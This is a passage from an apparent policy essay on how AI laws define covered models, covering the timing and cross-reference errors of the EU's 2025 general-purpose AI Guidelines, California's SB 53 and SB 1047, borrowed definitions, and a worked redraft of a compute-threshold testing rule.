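The Commission and American agencies also differ in how long they take. The Commission opened its consultation on the Guidelines in April 2025, raised the general-purpose criterion tenfold, and approved a text in July. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, reply to them and wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of significant rules typically adds months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales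 to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the procedure in the statute. The statute should state expressly that the agency may define the term, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

Legislation can move faster than its reputation suggests when politicians want it to. The EU published amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments mainly gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems and did not defer the duties for general-purpose models. These amendments had strong backing, and a technical correction to a threshold may have to wait for another change with similar support.

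California has the slowest of these arrangements. Justin Curl expected the state's Department of Technology to settle SB 53's definitions, but the department can only recommend changes, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the bill's last weeks. The department's yearly report covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

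The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a bill that followed the report's advice would change the definition in January 2028 at the earliest, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure. This process gives developers stable rules and makes elected members responsible for the scope of the law, but a mistake in the definition lasts at least a year after officials notice it.

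The final version of SB 1047 included a fallback worth copying, whichever route drafters take. If the agency had not adopted new thresholds by 2027, the original ones would have stayed in force until it did. Without such a clause, a late regulation can leave a law with no definition.

### Cross-references

The Guidelines that the European Commission approved on 18 July 2025 refer readers to the wrong place at least six times.

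| Reference | What the reader finds there | Where the matter is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph 28, on delegated acts | The paragraph that contains the reference | Paragraph 29 |
| Paragraph 31, on what a notification must contain | Advice on estimating compute before training | Paragraph 32 |
| Paragraph 60, on the one-third criterion | A general remark that companies may modify models | Paragraph 63 |
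| Paragraph 115, on the meaning of "training compute" | Enforcement dates | Paragraph 118 |
| Paragraph 116, on cumulative compute | The Commission's plans to review the Guidelines | Paragraph 119 |
| Section 3.3, on companies that modify models | No such section | Section 3.2 |

Three stray paragraph numbers seem to have caused the wrong cross-references. Number 21 sits inside the example about a music generator, and numbers 42 and 59 each fall on what looks like part of a list. References to text before paragraph 21 are correct, the next ones are off by one, and the later ones are off by three. Readers can't fix every later reference by adding three, because a late reference to paragraph 80, on acceptable licence terms, is correct. A footnote also cites Article 52(1) of the Act, on notification, for the 10^25 threshold, which is in Article 51(2).

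These mistakes are unlikely to mislead a lawyer for long, but a company checking whether it must notify the Commission will look for a threshold in paragraph 60 and find none. In a binding text, a similar mistake can change the outcome, as the two notes numbered 2 in the 2025 export rule might have done.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the July text was a draft, which the Commission planned to adopt formally once it was translated into all EU languages. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers the Guidelines in 24 languages and lists the document approving the draft separately. The adopted version may have corrected the numbering. If so, paragraph 118 of the July text is now paragraph 115, and the paragraph on safety terms in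 open licences has moved from 84 to 81. Anyone who cites a paragraph should therefore give the date of the version.

Drafters can avoid most of this by referring to a defined term instead of a number and asking someone who did not write the text to follow every reference after the last edit.

### Borrowed definitions, tracing and glossaries

Borrowing a definition that courts and companies already know reduces disputes if it fits the new term. SB 1047 defined "artificial intelligence" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. California's legislators then carelessly used nearly the same words in SB 53 to define "artificial intelligence model". The definition describes a system, but engineers treat a model as one component of a system, so a lawyer can argue under SB 53 that connecting a model to a new tool modifies the model.

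Lawmakers internationally have also copied the OECD's definitions. Sun and colleagues trace many definitions to a 2009 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and conclude that the copying made laws more alike but also spread the ambiguities. A drafter who borrows a definition should therefore check what it originally described. One who departs from a familiar definition should give the reason in an explanatory note, because a lawyer will otherwise assume that the different wording is meant to change the meaning.

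A drafting office could copy their method. They searched official documents for words such as "definition" and "glossary", recorded each definition with its source and date, and noted which texts cited which. They also listed the parts of a language model, including its weights, prompts, add-on files from fine-tuning and output filters, and classified each as belonging to the model or the system. For each part, a drafter can ask whether the proposed rule should treat a change to it as a change to the model.

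Schwab and colleagues have published a data set of the definitions they found in their twenty jurisdictions, so a drafter can see how a term is used elsewhere. Its versions are dated, which lets the drafter cite a fixed copy. The data set also records where a law has no definition. Broader inventories, such as the OECD's policy navigator with its 89 national profiles, usually list the laws without the duties they impose.

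The EU and the United States published a shared glossary of AI terms in 2023 through their Trade and Technology Council, and international standards bodies maintain others. But a glossary has no force unless a law or contract adopts it, and it may omit the terms that cause trouble. For example, Sun and colleagues describe a survey by Matthijs Maas that reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms but defined neither "AI model" nor "AI system".

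There is little evidence that these tools help. Sun and colleagues applied their proposed definitions to past disputes, which shows how the definitions would classify the facts but not whether the parties would have stopped arguing. Neither they nor Schwab and colleagues tested whether drafters who use such collections write clearer laws. Sun and colleagues also report that a 2019 study by Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers compare it with human thinking and behaviour. A common list does not remove that difference, but it may reveal it before a bill passes.

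### One sentence redrafted

Engineers, lawyers and policymakers would read most of the words in this invented rule differently: "A developer shall test any frontier model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPS before deployment."

| Word | How readers may differ | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOPS | A speed or a total | "integer or floating-point operations in total" |
| trained with | Pre-training only, or all later training and synthetic data too | A counting rule |
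| frontier model | The best models of the day, or any model over the line | "covered model", which has no everyday meaning |
| developer | Whoever trained the model first, or whoever trained it last | A definition with a floor for small modifications |
| test | A set of benchmarks, or an assessment of danger | "assess for catastrophic risk" |
| deployment | Use in production, or access for outsiders | A list of events |
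| before | Once, or before every new version | A first assessment and a schedule |

Without the first repair, the rule would cover no one, because no company could reach 10^26 operations per second. The other repairs involve choices, and the redraft below assumes that the rule's purpose is to find catastrophic risks early and that a government agency administers it.

1. This rule exists so that developers look for catastrophic risk before people can rely on a model, copy it or use it to build other models.
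2. A "covered model" is a model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in total, or one that somebody trained to imitate a listed covered model using more than 10^24 operations in total. Developers must report covered models to the agency, which publishes a list. Versions that one company makes from the same large pre-training run are one model.
3. The total includes pre-training, all later training and the generation of unpublished training data, including discarded samples, whoever did the work. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of models whose weights are not in this one.
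4. The "developer" is the person who trains the model or has it trained. Anyone who trains another person's model further is the developer of the result only if the further training takes more than 10^24 operations in total.
5. The developer must assess a covered model for catastrophic risk before first giving another person or company access to it, publishing its weights, or using it for anything except developing or testing that same model. Giving outsiders access only to test the model does not count. If training continues, the developer must repeat the assessment every three months.
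6. Before publishing the weights, the developer must also assess a copy from which it has removed the safeguards.
7. "Catastrophic risk" has the meaning that California's SB 53 gave it on 1 January 2026, reading "covered model" for "frontier model" and "developer" for "frontier developer".
8. The agency may change the numbers in this rule, or replace operations with another measure, by a regulation that serves paragraph 1. It must review them every year. Until it acts, these numbers apply.
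9. If staff use a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to write product code, the duty applies. If a university uses 10^23 operations to train an imitation of a listed model, it does not.

Paragraph 7 shows the problem with borrowing a definition. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. Copying that definition unchanged would also bring in California's tests for those two terms, so a small distilled model would never count as posing a catastrophic risk, however dangerous it was. The date matters too, because without one readers could disagree about whether later Californian amendments change this rule.

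Three models test the redraft:

| Model | The original sentence | The redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations to imitate the company's own model of 2 × 10^26 | An engineer would exclude it; a policymaker would want it covered | Covered under paragraph 2 |
| An open-weight model of 9.8 × 10^25 operations that another company fine-tunes with 4 × 10^24 | Unclear whether it is covered and who is responsible | Covered; the second company is the developer |
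| A model of 3 × 10^26 operations that only staff use | An engineer would call it deployed; a Californian lawyer would not | Covered; the company must assess it before staff use it for other work |

The rule now covers the distilled model, but "imitate" is now its weakest word. Text on the web includes a great deal of output from well-known models, and a company that trained on it could be accused of imitating them. The rescinded export rule addressed this with a test of whether more than a tenth of the training operations used data from one other model. Adding that test would help, but it would require counting another figure. The 10^24 floor exempts students and hobbyists. At 50 per cent utilisation, 10^24 operations in BF16 format would take about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost over a million dollars at $2 an hour.

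For the fine-tuned model, the redraft is stricter than the EU's one-third rule, under which the second company would normally have no duties as a provider. The second company still has to find out how much compute the first one used, and if its estimate is an uncertain 9.8 × 10^25, it would be wise to do the assessment anyway. The redraft leaves a small gap, because if two companies in turn each add 9 × 10^23 operations to a model that stands at 9.9 × 10^25, the result is over the threshold and nobody counts as its developer.

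The floor also lets people strip a model's safeguards without assessing the result. Training a dense model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 200,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, roughly one two-millionth of the floor. Under paragraph 6, the company that publishes the weights must therefore examine a stripped copy before release, because a duty on the person who removes the safeguards would be almost impossible to enforce.

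The definition is clearest for the internal-only model. The words "that same model" mean that a laboratory may run a model to test or improve it, but must assess it before using it to design a successor from a new pre-training run. Staff could still dispute some cases, such as a model that writes software for both its own training and other projects. The duty to assess that model would begin with its first use for another project.

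### What precision costs

The original sentence has 15 words and the redraft has about 330. SB 1047's definition of a covered model also grew, from about 80 words in May 2024 to almost 290 in the final version. A longer text has more places for mistakes, and fewer people read all of it. Moving the counting rule and examples to an annex helps, as long as the main text makes the annex binding.

A precise definition is also easier to evade. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A company that plans a run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and give up about 2 per cent of its compute, which would hardly affect the model. A presumption combined with a capability test is harder to evade this way, because a capable model below the threshold is still covered, but it gives honest companies less certainty.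 A drafter who chooses a bright line should expect models to cluster just under it and should ask the agency to look there first.

Third, clarifying a definition takes time and can lose votes. Each clarification makes it clear to some company that the rule applies to it, and that company may then oppose the bill. Legislators amended SB 1047 repeatedly after objections from industry, and the governor still vetoed it. SB 53 became narrower before it passed. Its sponsors raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", which left one fewer term to define. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the amended text on 11 September 2025, six days after the date on the amendments, and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. That schedule also left little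 time to test the definitions on models that are hard to classify.

A drafter who can win only a few changes should start with the unit and the trigger. Replacing "FLOPS" with "operations in total" adds only a few words and is unlikely to lose a vote. Replacing "deployment" with a list of events will cause an argument about internal use, but legislators can have that argument while they can still change the text. Otherwise, a company and an official will have it after a model is already running.
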